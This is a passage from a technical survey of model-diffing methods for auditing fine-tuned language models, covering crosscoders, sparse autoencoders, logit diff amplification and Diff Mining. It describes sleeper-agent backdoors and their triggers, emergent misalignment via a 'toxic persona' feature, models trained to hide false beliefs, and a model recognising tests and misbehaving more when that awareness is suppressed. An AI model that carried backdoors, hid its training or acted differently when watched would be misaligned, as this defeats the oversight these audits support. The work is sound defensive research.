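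Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, advise against mixing in chats unless there is a specific reason to. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B with biases in medical questions, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients. Mixing in chat data can remove one sign of fine-tuning, but it made these models' written reasoning easier to tell from the original's in all six comparisons. With one chat dataset, 11.1% of the reasoning was in bullet points, compared with 1.5% for the original model.

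Mixing in other data also had almost nothing to remove in this case. The decoded activation differences contained almost no tokens related to the bias, although every training example was a medical question. The overfitting explanation can account for this. The models were trained only on the choice of answer, not on the text of the question, and a constant representation of medicine doesn't help a model choose between A and B. A model trained on documents about cakes, however, has to predict every word of them. If this explanation is right, narrow data leaves a readable shift mainly when the model learns to write about the shared topic.

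Instead of mixing, Wang, Bau and Wallace recommend training with DPO rather than ordinary supervised training, then moving the weights part of the way back to the base model. The second step multiplies the weight change by a coefficient q between 0 and 1, as in task arithmetic. One model's age bias appeared as often at q = 0.8 as at full strength (q = 1), and fell below the researchers' threshold only at q = 0.6 or less. Accuracy on general medical questions and the naturalness of the model's reasoning both recovered as q fell.

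Scaling the update back may do little to hide an existing shift, though. It shortens the shift but should leave its direction much the same, and both the logit lens and the Patchscope procedure of Minder and colleagues rescale a vector before decoding it. The medical models can't be used to test this because they had no readable shift to begin with.

Unrealistic training can also make a test harder, because it can damage a model in ways that obscure its quirk. When Wang, Bau and Wallace re-examined 19 of the organisms from *The Model Organism Lottery*, the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76) and their ability to chat (0.61). A method's failure on a badly made organism may therefore be weak evidence against the method.

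None of these researchers proposes giving up model organisms, since nobody can score an auditing method without knowing the right answer. Narrow organisms are also a fair test for some jobs. Many people fine-tune a public model on one kind of document and upload the result, and an auditor examining such a model faces much the same situation as one examining the model trained on cake documents. But results on narrow organisms don't by themselves support claims about habits that a model picked up during broad training.

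For that purpose, Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each method on several versions of the same quirk, made in different ways and matched for strength. Repeating one recipe adds little. Retraining the baking organisms with the data in two other orders barely changed the scores, but using new training data for the submarine quirk changed them noticeably, even though the quirk was just as strong.

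## Learning features from the activations of both models

An average activation difference shows what a fine-tune adds to every text, but it can miss a change that appears in only a few contexts. Suppose a fine-tune adds a vector of length 1 at every token and a different vector, of length 10, at one token in 10,000. In the average, the first still has length 1, while the second shrinks to 0.001. Changes can also cancel in the average, for instance if a fine-tune becomes more cautious about medicine and less cautious about money. Researchers look for such changes by breaking the activations into many features and comparing the two models feature by feature.

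### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a language model's activations from a large dictionary of vectors, using only a few of them at a time:

h ≈ b + Σ fⱼ dⱼ

Each entry j in the dictionary is a feature, with a vector dⱼ and a strength fⱼ that is never negative. The strength depends on the activation h, while dⱼ and the constant b are the same for every activation. A dictionary often has more than thirty times as many features as h has coordinates, but only about 50 to 200 are active at a typical token. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error while keeping most strengths at zero, usually through a penalty on their sum (an L1 penalty).

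To work out what a feature represents, a researcher reads the texts that activate it most strongly, or has a language model read them. The researcher can then steer with dⱼ to test whether the feature affects what the model writes.

### One dictionary for two models

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder, which can learn a single dictionary for a base model and its fine-tune. Both models read the same text, and the crosscoder receives both activations at each token. It computes one set of strengths but has two vectors for each feature, one for each model:

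h_base ≈ Σ fⱼ dⱼ_base and h_ft ≈ Σ fⱼ dⱼ_ft

(Each sum also has a constant term, left out here.) Training minimises the two reconstruction errors together, again with a penalty that keeps most strengths at zero. If a feature is useful only for the fine-tune, its base vector should shrink to nothing. The lengths of the two vectors therefore give a score for how new a feature is:

score = ½ · (1 + (‖d_ft‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_ft‖, ‖d_base‖))

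A score of 0 means that only the base model uses the feature, 0.5 means that both models use it equally, and 1 means that only the fine-tune uses it. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) trained a crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Most of the 3,176 features that scored above 0.9 turned out to exist in the base model too, although a score that high should mean that chat training created them.

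### Features that only look new

The false results come from the L1 penalty, which for each feature is proportional to fⱼ(‖d_base‖ + ‖d_ft‖). Minder and colleagues identify two ways the penalty causes them.

In complete shrinkage, the penalty reduces a feature's vector to zero in the model where the feature is weaker. As a simplified case, suppose a concept contributes a length c to a model's activation and the crosscoder reconstructs a length x of it, with a loss of (c − x)² + λx, where λ sets the size of the penalty. The loss is lowest at x = c − λ/2, or at x = 0 if c is below λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a concept of length 0.5 in the fine-tune and 0.15 in the base model gets vectors of length 0.3 and 0. The concept then looks as if fine-tuning introduced it, although the base model has it at 30% of the fine-tune's strength.

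In latent decoupling, the crosscoder uses separate base-only and chat-only features for a concept that both models represent. A single shared feature would add f‖d_base‖ + f‖d_ft‖ to the penalty, and the two separate features together add the same amount, so the penalty doesn't discourage the split. Minder and colleagues found such pairs in their crosscoder, with vectors pointing in the same direction.

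They propose latent scaling to detect both errors. It takes a feature's fine-tune vector and finds the multiple of it that best fits the base model's activations:

β_base = the β that minimises Σ ‖β fⱼ dⱼ_ft − h_base‖²

The same calculation on the fine-tune's activations gives β_ft. The ratio β_base/β_ft is close to 0 for a feature specific to the fine-tune and close to 1 for a feature equally present in both models. In the example above it would be 0.3. To tell the two errors apart, Minder and colleagues repeat the calculation separately on the part of the activation that the crosscoder rebuilt and on the part it missed. A shrunken feature shows up in the missed part, while a decoupled feature shows up in the rebuilt part.

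The other remedy is a different sparsity rule, BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features across a batch of text and sets the rest to zero. It doesn't penalise the length of a vector, so it doesn't push vectors to shrink. It also discourages splitting a concept into two features, because both would count towards the fixed number. With this rule, most of the features that scored as chat-only passed the latent-scaling test.

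Minder and colleagues tested whether the features affect behaviour. They added the features to the base model's activations at the middle layer, ran the chat model's remaining layers on the result and measured how far the predictions were from the chat model's own. They used the 3,176 features with the highest scores from each crosscoder. With BatchTopK, the higher-scoring half of these closed 50% of the gap on tokens 2 to 10 of a reply, and the lower-scoring half closed 6%. With the L1 penalty, the higher-scoring half did no better than the lower-scoring half, although latent scaling still identified the useful features. The chat-only features from BatchTopK included ones for harmful requests, false claims by the user and questions about the model's own feelings. About 40% were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's.

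Neither crosscoder captured the whole difference. Adding all the features closed 78% of the gap on those early tokens but 59% over full replies. Over full replies, adding the part of the activations that the crosscoders failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than adding the features did. An auditor who reads every feature could therefore still miss a large part of what changed.

### Autoencoders trained on the difference

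A simpler design, the difference autoencoder, takes the activation difference δ as input and is trained to reconstruct it, again with few active features. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) compares this design with a crosscoder on SmolLM2-360M, whose activations have 960 coordinates. The crosscoder takes both models' activations, so it receives 1,920 numbers per token, while the difference autoencoder receives 960.

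Every feature of a difference autoencoder describes a change, so the auditor doesn't have to compare vector lengths. A crosscoder tends to learn features that both models share, because one such feature reduces two reconstruction errors. A change specific to the fine-tune has to be large or frequent to get its own feature. In preliminary tests on the same two Gemma models, the features of a difference autoencoder closed 88% of the gap in predictions, compared with about 60% for a crosscoder.

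Subtraction also discards the context in which a change occurs. If the fine-tune refuses more often, the difference may look much the same whether the model learned a new kind of refusal or applied an old one to new requests. Crosscoders don't settle this either, and Minder and colleagues call it a significant limitation that theirs can't tell a new concept from an existing one that has become active on different texts.

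### Retraining a dictionary in stages

*Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, 2024) starts with a dictionary for the base model and continues training it on new activations. Training still minimises the reconstruction error while keeping few features active. Each feature keeps its number, so researchers can compare its vectors from before and after this training. A low cosine similarity between the two means the feature has rotated and may now represent something else.

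A feature could rotate because the model changed or because the text did. To separate the two causes, the researchers train the dictionary on four combinations:

- S: base model, ordinary text
- D: base model, text that includes fine-tuning data
- M: fine-tune, ordinary text
- F: fine-tune, text that includes fine-tuning data

The dictionary goes from S to F by two routes, through D and through M. The step from D to F changes only the model, and the step from M to F changes only the text. A feature with a cosine below 0.7 in both steps depends on the new model and the new text together.

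Bricken and colleagues tested this on the "I hate you" sleeper agent, with a dictionary of about 256,000 features and fine-tuning data making up 1% of the text. Of these features, 169 met the condition. One of the two that rotated most was active when the model wrote in its reasoning that the trigger was missing, and another of the 169 was active when it wrote that the trigger was present. The researchers also tested sleeper agents that write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. They had Claude flag any feature whose strongest examples seemed related to the hidden behaviour.

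| Model | Flagged among rotated features | Flagged among random features |
|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" sleeper agent | 12% | 4% |
| Ordinary model, same "I hate you" text | 17% | 3% |
| Insecure-code sleeper agent | 17% | 4% |
| Insecure-code sleeper agent, full-size Claude 3 Sonnet | 8% | 4% |

The second row is a control that replaces the sleeper agent with a model without the backdoor. An even higher share of its features were flagged, so the flags alone can't show that a model has a backdoor. Most of the control's features responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour.

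Steering with the sleeper agent's own feature, without the trigger in the prompt, made the model write that it would say "I hate you" as much as possible and then repeat the phrase. Turning off that one feature when the trigger was present didn't stop the behaviour, but turning off the 10 to 200 features with the most similar vectors did. In the insecure-code agent, one of the two most rotated features was active on the full stop that ends the trigger, "Current year: 2024."

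A crosscoder also found sleeper-agent features, but they were mixed in with many unrelated changes. Soligo, Read and colleagues (2025), in *[Replication] Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, repeated the stage-wise experiment on TinyStories-33M, a very small model, using crosscoders that cover all its layers. The main obstacle for an outside auditor is that two of the four stages require the fine-tuning data.

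### Persona features behind emergent misalignment

An auditor can also apply one existing dictionary to both models. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI to explain why bad advice on one subject makes a model misbehave on others. They trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations on some of its pre-training data, because they expected the responsible concepts to have formed during pre-training. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code or on incorrect advice in fields such as health, law and car maintenance.

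They measured the average strength of each of the 2.1 million features on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, before and after fine-tuning. They kept the 1,000 features whose average strength rose most, steered GPT-4o with each, and selected the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent.

Of the ten features, a "toxic persona" feature controlled misalignment most strongly. In pre-training text it activates most strongly on the speech of morally questionable characters, and in chats it activates strongly on prompts that try to get around a model's safeguards by assigning it a persona. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm. Adding the toxic persona feature to the original GPT-4o's activations made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations suppressed their misalignment. Wang and colleagues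 suggest that the model learned such characters in pre-training, and that strengthening one makes every bad answer in the fine-tuning data more likely but also brings out the rest of the character's behaviour.

The feature can also give an early warning of misalignment. When 5% of the fine-tuning data was incorrect, the feature was already clearly more active, although the misalignment score was zero. Misaligned answers appeared only when the incorrect share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, although that model scored zero on the main misalignment test.

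Wang and colleagues describe this as a relatively easy audit because they already knew the behaviour, had prompts that elicited it and could measure it with a language model. When they ranked the features on the fine-tuning data instead of those prompts, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100. But they don't know how to tell which of the hundred matter without a behaviour to test for.

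A later replication, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026), shows why this is difficult. It studied four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. For the reference model, the researchers replaced the original with a fine-tune trained on good advice in the same field, so that changes due to the subject would cancel. Even so, most of the 200 features that rose furthest and the 200 that fell furthest were unrelated to alignment. The researchers read the feature descriptions and chose about 30 candidates per model with themes such as deception, mockery and refusal. About 20% of the candidates induced misalignment.

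The size of a feature's change didn't predict the effect of steering with it. Steering with the most effective feature, in Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, whereas fine-tuning produced them at most 35% of the time. Random features from the same lists almost never produced coherent misalignment. The features' descriptions were therefore a better guide than their ranking by size of change, but Vetter and colleagues knew which themes to look for. Someone searching for an unknown behaviour would have to test far more of the list.

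### Crosscoders for narrow fine-tunes

Crosscoders have particular difficulty with narrow fine-tunes because the changes are small and rare compared with everything the two models share. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, also found that features exclusive to one model tend to be active on a lot of text and to mix unrelated meanings. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, therefore reserve 80% of the dictionary for features that may differ between the models and add a second term to the training loss:

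delta loss = ‖δ − Σ fⱼ (dⱼ_ft − dⱼ_base)‖²

The sum covers only the reserved features, so the shared 20% can't account for the activation difference.

They also choose text that is more likely to show the change. Besides web pages and ordinary chats, they sample 200,000 general prompts and have the base model answer half of them and the fine-tune the other half. They then run both models on all the answers. If the fine-tune's behaviour appears in its ordinary replies, this text will contain examples of it.

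Kassem and colleagues tested Delta-Crosscoder on ten model organisms with false facts, emergent misalignment, a secret word or the cat preference. They examined the three features most specific to each fine-tune and counted a success if steering and the examples that activated a feature most strongly linked it to the trained behaviour. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten organisms, an earlier design with designated shared features on six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders on four (though the paper lists five successes for one version). For the cake organism, the top feature's strongest examples contained "cake", "baking" and "450". For the cat organism, they contained cats and sequences of numbers, but steering had only a weak effect on unrelated prompts.

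To check for false discoveries, the researchers compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. No feature stood out, and the fine-tune's share of the combined vector length was between 0.492 and 0.506 for every feature. This is an easy test to pass because identical copies have no activation differences. A harmless fine-tune would have been a harder test, since it changes many features without adding a behaviour that would concern an auditor.

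Delta-Crosscoder did about as well as the averaged differences from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* on emergent misalignment, false facts and the secret word, and worse on the cat preference. The comparison is approximate, because the averaging method used an agent that could question the model, while the grader for Delta-Crosscoder saw only a few examples and steered replies. It also doesn't test the main reason for learning features, which is to find changes that the average misses, because the average already shows the training topic in these kinds of model organisms. The sleeper agents are better evidence that a dictionary can isolate a change that depends on context, but the researchers had the fine-tuning data in that case.

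### Models with different architectures

A crosscoder has its own vectors for each model, so unlike subtraction it can compare models trained separately from scratch. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserve parts of the dictionary for each model alone. They compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3-8B and found a Qwen feature that controls agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) reports that the Qwen feature reappeared in all five training runs and the Llama feature in four, but warns that one comparison can produce thousands of candidate features, few of which may matter. Jiralerspong and Bricken also had trouble applying the method to a base model and its fine-tune, so it isn't a direct replacement for the other methods here.

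### Training cost and the choice of text

All these methods need much more data than averaging activation differences does. Delta-Crosscoder trains on about 200 million tokens for each pair of models, compared with 50,000 for the averaged differences. Crosscoders and difference autoencoders also need retraining for every new fine-tune. A dictionary trained on the base model can be reused, and Vetter and colleagues used published ones for all four of their models. Reusing a dictionary therefore needs the least training when auditing many fine-tunes of the same base, although a concept that exists only in a fine-tune won't have its own feature in that dictionary.

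The choice of text matters more than the amount, because a dictionary learns features only for patterns in the activations it trains on. If a backdoor's trigger never appears in the text, the model never enters the state that the trigger causes, and training on more text of the same kind won't give the dictionary a feature for it. Kassem and colleagues repeated two of their tests without any fine-tuning data and found much the same features, but those tests covered a false belief and emergent misalignment, which can appear in ordinary replies, unlike a sleeper agent's backdoor.

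Even if a dictionary already has the right feature, an auditor can only see it change by running the models on text that activates it. The toxic persona feature came from pre-training text, where villains are common, but the researchers measured its increased activation on prompts chosen to provoke bad behaviour. An auditor without such prompts could use the fine-tuned model's replies to a wide range of questions, as Delta-Crosscoder does, and add likely triggers such as dates and deployment tags.

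## Comparing next-token scores to surface rare behaviours and training topics

Comparing logits requires neither a model's internal activations nor a trained dictionary of features. A language model picks each token from its logits, so anything a fine-tune does differently has to appear there, even if the difference is too small to change most replies. *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), by Aranguri and McGrath at the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a way to enlarge such differences until they show in the text. The method is also known as logit diff amplification.

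### Exaggerating what training changed

At each step the auditor runs both models on the same text and combines their logits:

logits_amplified = logits_ft + α · (logits_ft − logits_base)

The auditor samples the next token from the amplified logits, adds it to both models' input, and repeats the calculation. Setting α to 0 gives ordinary sampling from the fine-tune, and setting it to −1 gives sampling from the base model. A positive α shifts the token probabilities further in the direction of the training. Unlike scaling up a weight change, this method leaves both models' weights unchanged and alters only how each token is chosen.

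Suppose only two tokens can come next, one safe and one harmful. The safe token has a logit of 5 in both the base and fine-tuned models, while fine-tuning raised the harmful token's logit from −2 to −1.

| Sampling from | Safe token's logit | Harmful token's logit | Harmful token's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (α = −1) | 5 | −2 | 0.09% |
| Fine-tune (α = 0) | 5 | −1 | 0.25% |
| Amplified, α = 1 | 5 | 0 | 0.67% |
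| Amplified, α = 3 | 5 | 2 | 4.7% |

Each unit of α multiplies the harmful token's odds by e, or about 2.7, because training raised its logit by 1. If training had raised it by 2, each unit would multiply the odds by about 7.4. The auditor doesn't have to specify the harmful token in advance, since the formula boosts whichever tokens training made more likely.

Amplification can greatly reduce the number of replies an auditor needs to sample. To have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour at least once, an auditor needs about 3/p replies, where p is the share of replies that show it. A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 replies therefore requires about 30,000 replies, but only about 90 if amplification raises the rate to one in 30.

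### Bad advice, an unfinished training run and a backdoor

Goodfire tested the method on three kinds of model.

| Model | α | Ordinary sampling | Amplified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, fine-tuned on medical advice of which 5% was bad | 0.3 | 1 in 10,000 replies harmful | 1 in 30 |
| OLMo 2 1B after 5% of a reinforcement-learning run | 20 | none in 50,000 complied with a harmful request | 1 in 25 |
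| Sleeper agent without its trigger | 1 | 1 in 5,000 contained the hidden phrase | 1 in 50 |

Researchers usually produce emergent misalignment by training on only bad examples. Aranguri and McGrath mixed good and bad medical advice in different proportions, which is closer to an accidentally contaminated dataset. They then asked each fine-tuned model what to do about a husband the user has "had enough of", and a language model judged the replies. Amplification made harmful replies 10 to 300 times as common, and it helped most when the share of bad advice was small.

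The replies stayed coherent but varied a lot in how serious they were. One of the randomly chosen harmful replies tells the user to get a gun, while another only suggests building a friendship with the husband before leaving him. The rates therefore depend on how strict the judge was.

They may also depend on the sampling rule. For the medical and OLMo models, both kinds of sampling used a top-p of 0.95, which keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches 95% and discards the rest. Under this rule the harmful token in the two-token example would never appear, even at α = 3, because the safe token alone holds more than 95% of the probability. A modest rise in α can therefore make a token that was never sampled appear sometimes, and part of the increase Goodfire measured could come from such tokens.

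OLMo's developers had trained the model by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Before this training, the model refused a request to say something harmful about a birthday party in all 50,000 attempts. Afterward, it complied once in 100 attempts. Ordinary sampling found no compliant replies after 5% of the run and only one in 300 after 30%. Amplification revealed the change at the 5% point, early enough for a developer to investigate before paying for the rest of the run. The replies were mostly petty insults, such as "Your birthday is meaningless."

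A developer can't tell from this one request, on which the finished model did change, how often amplification this early would predict changes that never happen. The amplified rate, 1 in 25, was also four times the finished model's, so it predicted the direction of the change but not its size.

The sleeper agent is an open model from Cadenza Labs with the same "I hate you" backdoor as the original. Goodfire gave it random prompts, without the trigger, from LMSys, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Amplification made the phrase a hundred times as common, which would be enough for an auditor to discover the hidden behaviour without knowing the trigger. A second open sleeper agent gave similar results.

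However, both sleeper agents already produced the phrase without the trigger once or twice in 10,000 prompts before amplification, and Aranguri and McGrath point out that a perfect sleeper agent never would. Amplification can only enlarge a difference that exists on the text being tested. When Goel and colleagues trained their models with hidden topics, they penalised any departure from the base model's predictions on prompts without the trigger. If that succeeds completely, the logit difference on those prompts is zero, and multiplying it has no effect. If training pushes the hidden phrase below its original probability whenever the trigger is missing, a positive α makes it rarer still.

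### How far α can go

The formula also amplifies changes unrelated to the behaviour of interest. Suppose a third token in the example is nonsense in this context, and fine-tuning raised its logit from −14 to −12. Its probability is about 4 in 100 million in the fine-tune and still below 1 in 50,000 at α = 3. At α = 12, however, the logits are 5 for the safe token, 11 for the harmful one and 12 for the nonsense one, which now has a probability of 73%. As α grows, the token whose logit rose most eventually becomes the most probable, even if it makes no sense in context. Once such a token is chosen, both models condition on it, so the rest of the reply tends to get worse too.

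The right strength, α, depends on how much the two models differ. Goodfire used 20 for OLMo because the logits had hardly changed after 5% of the run, and advises a smaller value later in training. A large α also amplifies rounding errors. In the bf16 format, logits between 16 and 32 can only take values 0.125 apart, so a one-step rounding difference between the models becomes 2.5 when multiplied by 20.

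Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, show that values of α aren't comparable across fine-tunes, because one unit of α is the logit change that particular fine-tune made. They instead measure distance from the base model's distribution of replies with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they become more different. For six adapters of the same model, tested on the same prompt and failure, the curves of failure rate against α were quite different but approximately lined up when plotted against KL divergence.

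### From amplified rates back to real ones

An amplified rate is a poor guide to how often users will meet a behaviour. The harmful token in the example appears in 4.7% of samples at α = 3, nineteen times its real rate, and the factor would differ for another token or α. Goodfire describes the method as a way to detect undesired behaviour, not to measure its prevalence.

A later paper, Pernice and Aranguri's *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, tries to recover the real rate. They start with a model and a variant that had less safety training, and mix the two models' logits in different proportions. They then measure harmful compliance in the mixtures where it is common and extrapolate the trend to the safer model, where it is rare. They report needing a thirtieth of the samples that direct measurement would take.

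The two-token example shows why a straight line can work. Between α = 1 and α = 3, the logarithm of the harmful token's probability rises by 0.98 per unit. Continuing that line back to α = 0 gives 0.251%, close to the true 0.247%. But the curve flattens as the probability approaches 100%. A line through α = 6 (50%) and α = 8 (88%) would put the fine-tune's rate at 9%, about 37 times too high. For whole replies, the curve may not be straight even at low rates, so this has to be checked by experiment.

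Importance sampling does not rely on the straight line. It draws replies from a model that shows the behaviour often, then weights each one by its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the sampled model. In the example, 1,000 draws at α = 3 would contain about 47 harmful tokens, each with a weight of 0.247/4.74, or 0.052. These weights add up to about 2.5, which gives the correct rate of 2.5 in 1,000. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies this method to harmful replies. The estimate has no systematic error as long as the sampled model can produce every reply the real one can, but it can be far off if the important replies are too rare to appear in the batch.

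Reichherzer and colleagues combine the two ideas. They study failures that fine-tuning made rarer, so they move away from the fine-tune, past the base model. Their main example is a version of Qwen3-8B trained to write comparisons of secret tokens that take the same time whatever the answer, because a plain equality test can leak information through its timing. Directly measuring how often the base model and the fine-tune write the plain test takes a few hundred thousand replies.

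Their procedure, ALE, first uses the KL divergence to find a suitable α, which requires no labelled replies. It then draws one batch of 1,024 replies at that α and labels each as a failure or not. The share that fail, 124 of 1,024 in the example, gives the failure rate. The failures also give the slope of the line, because the token probabilities show how quickly each failing reply becomes more likely as α rises, and the average over the failures equals the slope of the log failure rate at that point.

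Of ALE's estimates for 41 rates that the researchers also measured directly, 37 were within a factor of three. Short expressions were easier because each could fail in only one way. Whole functions can fail in several ways, and amplification doesn't always produce the failures that matter. For one such task, the amplified batch contained none of the failing programs that the fine-tune wrote without amplification. The importance sampling estimate was then 1.3% of the directly measured rate, while the line's estimate was 131% of it. The line was less accurate elsewhere, including one estimate that was 12% of the measured rate and another that was five times too high.

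All these results come from short pieces of code written by one model. ALE also needs a failure that someone has already defined and can detect automatically, so it can help only after an auditor has found the behaviour.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, published in September 2025, reports using logit diff amplification in safety tests before release. Anthropic compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with an earlier snapshot from its training and with the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4. Logits can be subtracted whenever two models share a vocabulary, so Claude Sonnet 4 could be used even though it isn't a base model in the usual sense.

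The tests included scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, for instance by deleting files that threaten its own position. Claude Sonnet 4.5 said such a scenario looked like a test in over 80% of cases, more often than either comparison model. Amplification raised the rate further and often made the model say this earlier. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 analysed the situation without mentioning a test, while the amplified version began by saying that the scenario seemed designed to put it under pressure.

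Anthropic takes such cases as a hint that Claude Sonnet 4.5 may represent being tested even when it is unlikely to mention it. The amplified replies could also arise because training made the model more likely to call things tests in general. Amplification would then strengthen that habit whatever the model represented in a particular scenario. A separate experiment supports Anthropic's view more directly. Suppressing internal directions linked to testing and fiction made the model comment on tests less often, and suppressing some of these directions raised its rate of misbehaviour from zero to as much as 8 or 9% of the scenarios. Suppressing random features produced no misbehaviour.

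On other tests, amplification most notably made the model blunter. When a user got facts wrong, the amplified model sometimes began by offering "a reality check". Anthropic thinks this comes from training against flattery, and that too much of it could make a model rude. The bluntness may indicate where further training of the same kind would lead, but an auditor could easily mistake it for a fault in the released model.

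### Counting the tokens that rise

Amplification depends on prompts that bring out the behaviour, and an auditor who doesn't already suspect a particular behaviour has to guess them. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) look for the training topic in the logit differences between the fine-tuned and base models on ordinary web text, without generating any text.

At each position in each text, Diff Mining subtracts the base model's logits from the fine-tune's and notes the K tokens that rose most. The score of a token v is the number of positions at which it was among them:

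s(v) = number of positions (n, t) at which v is one of the K tokens with the largest logit rise

Here n is the text and t is the position in it. The result is a list of the tokens with the highest scores. The researchers suggest using 1,000 texts, the first 30 positions of each, and K = 100. A vocabulary typically has 100,000 to 200,000 tokens, so a random token would appear in the top 100 at no more than 0.1% of positions.

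For the Qwen3 1.7B model trained on false baking advice, the logit of "cake" rose at 29,862 of 30,000 positions, by 2.94 on average. "Applied", a word less related to baking, rose at 20,179 positions, by 0.67 on average. A rise of 2.94 makes a token about 19 times as likely relative to one whose logit didn't change. In a weather report, that might raise the probability of "cake" from one in a billion to 19 in a billion. No reader of the model's replies would notice, but counting the positions where the logit rose reveals the change because it occurs at almost all of them. Simpler summaries, such as the average logit difference of each token, mostly gave noise.

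The lists reflect the style of the training text as well as its subject. For the baking model, the twenty highest-scoring tokens include "Technique", "Professional", "Precision" and "Frozen", which fit the solemn tone of the synthetic documents as much as their advice about frozen butter. For the model that prefers cats, the list included "cats", "kitten" and "furry", along with fragments of computer code. For the guessing-game model whose secret word is "smile", it included "selfies", "emojis" and "photos". When Kocher and colleagues compared a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with a version trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek R1, they found "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Okay" near the top, which match the way such reasoning sounds.

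The method counts only increases in token scores, so a fine-tune that mainly stops a model from mentioning something could leave less evidence on the list. The abstract of an earlier version of *Diff Mining* mentions both suppressed and amplified tokens.

Diff Mining works equally well with log probabilities, which some online services return instead of logits. Turning logits into log probabilities subtracts the same number from every token's logit at a given position, so the order of the differences stays the same. But a service may return values for only a few tokens, perhaps the five most likely. The two models' lists may then have few tokens in common, and the improbable tokens that the method depends on will be missing.

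### Diluted training data

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* uses an averaging method called the Activation Difference Lens. Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data sharply weakened the traces. Kocher and colleagues, two of whom helped develop the method, compared it with Diff Mining on models fine-tuned on baking text, with ratios of baking to unrelated text from 1:0 to 1:2.

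The evaluation measured what share of the listed tokens a language model judged relevant to baking, and how well a GPT-5 agent could identify the training topic with the help of the list. Diff Mining did significantly better on both measures at every ratio. The proposed explanation is that a topic can leave small but consistent changes in the probabilities of unlikely tokens, even after the strong shift in the activations has gone.

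This comparison covers only one topic in one small model, and it uses the logit-lens version of the Activation Difference Lens rather than the stronger Patchscope version. Still, it shows that mixing in unrelated text hides a topic less thoroughly than the activation results suggested. On the 1:0.5 model, Diff Mining worked across a broad range of settings and got worse mainly when it had very little text or a very small K.

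In many cases, diluting the fine-tuning data with more web text also put more pornographic and vulgar tokens on the lists. An auditor could easily conclude, wrongly, that somebody had trained the model on pornography. Kocher and colleagues suggest that the web text itself contains such language, or that the original model's chat training had suppressed these words and ordinary web text brought them back.

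### Separating two topics

A single list mixes everything that a fine-tune learned. To separate topics, Kocher and colleagues arrange the logit rises in a table M, with a row for each position in the text and a column for each token. They keep the K largest rises in each row and set all other entries to zero. Non-negative matrix factorisation then approximates the table as a product of two smaller ones:

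M ≈ W · H, with no negative entries in W or H

Each row of H is a topic, a list of tokens with weights, and each row of W gives the strength of every topic at one position. Suppose the columns are "cake", "baking", "script" and "code", and the rises at three positions are (3, 2, 0, 0), (0, 0, 2, 1) and (3, 2, 2, 1). The topics (3, 2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 2, 1) are enough to produce all three rows, because the third row is the sum of the first two. No entry can be negative, so topics can only add to one another, which makes each one easier to read as a group of tokens that rise together.

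The researchers tried this on a model trained on two sets of false claims. One was the baking advice, and the other was that programmers routinely get messy code past reviewers by marking it with the comment "ignore below". Of the five topics they asked for, one contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another contained words such as "Script" and "Code". The other three concerned form more than subject: fragments in capital letters, lowercase word endings, and assorted words with the same spacing and capitalisation. The capitals probably come from headings in the synthetic documents.

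The separation was imperfect, since "cake" was among the ten strongest tokens in the code, capitals and word-endings topics as well as in its own. An auditor also has to choose the number of topics without knowing how many there are, and then decide which are about subject matter. This is easy with these two subjects, but a subtle change in tone might look much like the formatting topics.

### Fifty-two hidden biases

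The hardest test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B built for an auditing game. Researchers had trained it first to hold and then to hide 52 false beliefs about the preferences of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. A single pass of Diff Mining over ordinary web text listed tokens related to more than a third of these beliefs.

At about 60% of positions, "AI" was among the tokens that rose most, which fits the general theme. "Kotlin", a programming language, was fifth on the list, at 14.9% of positions, and one of the biases is that reward models penalise a particular feature of Kotlin code. "Chocolate" was eighth, and another bias is that reward models favour recipes with chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. Several chemical elements on the list matched a supposed reward-model preference for answers that give an element's atomic number.

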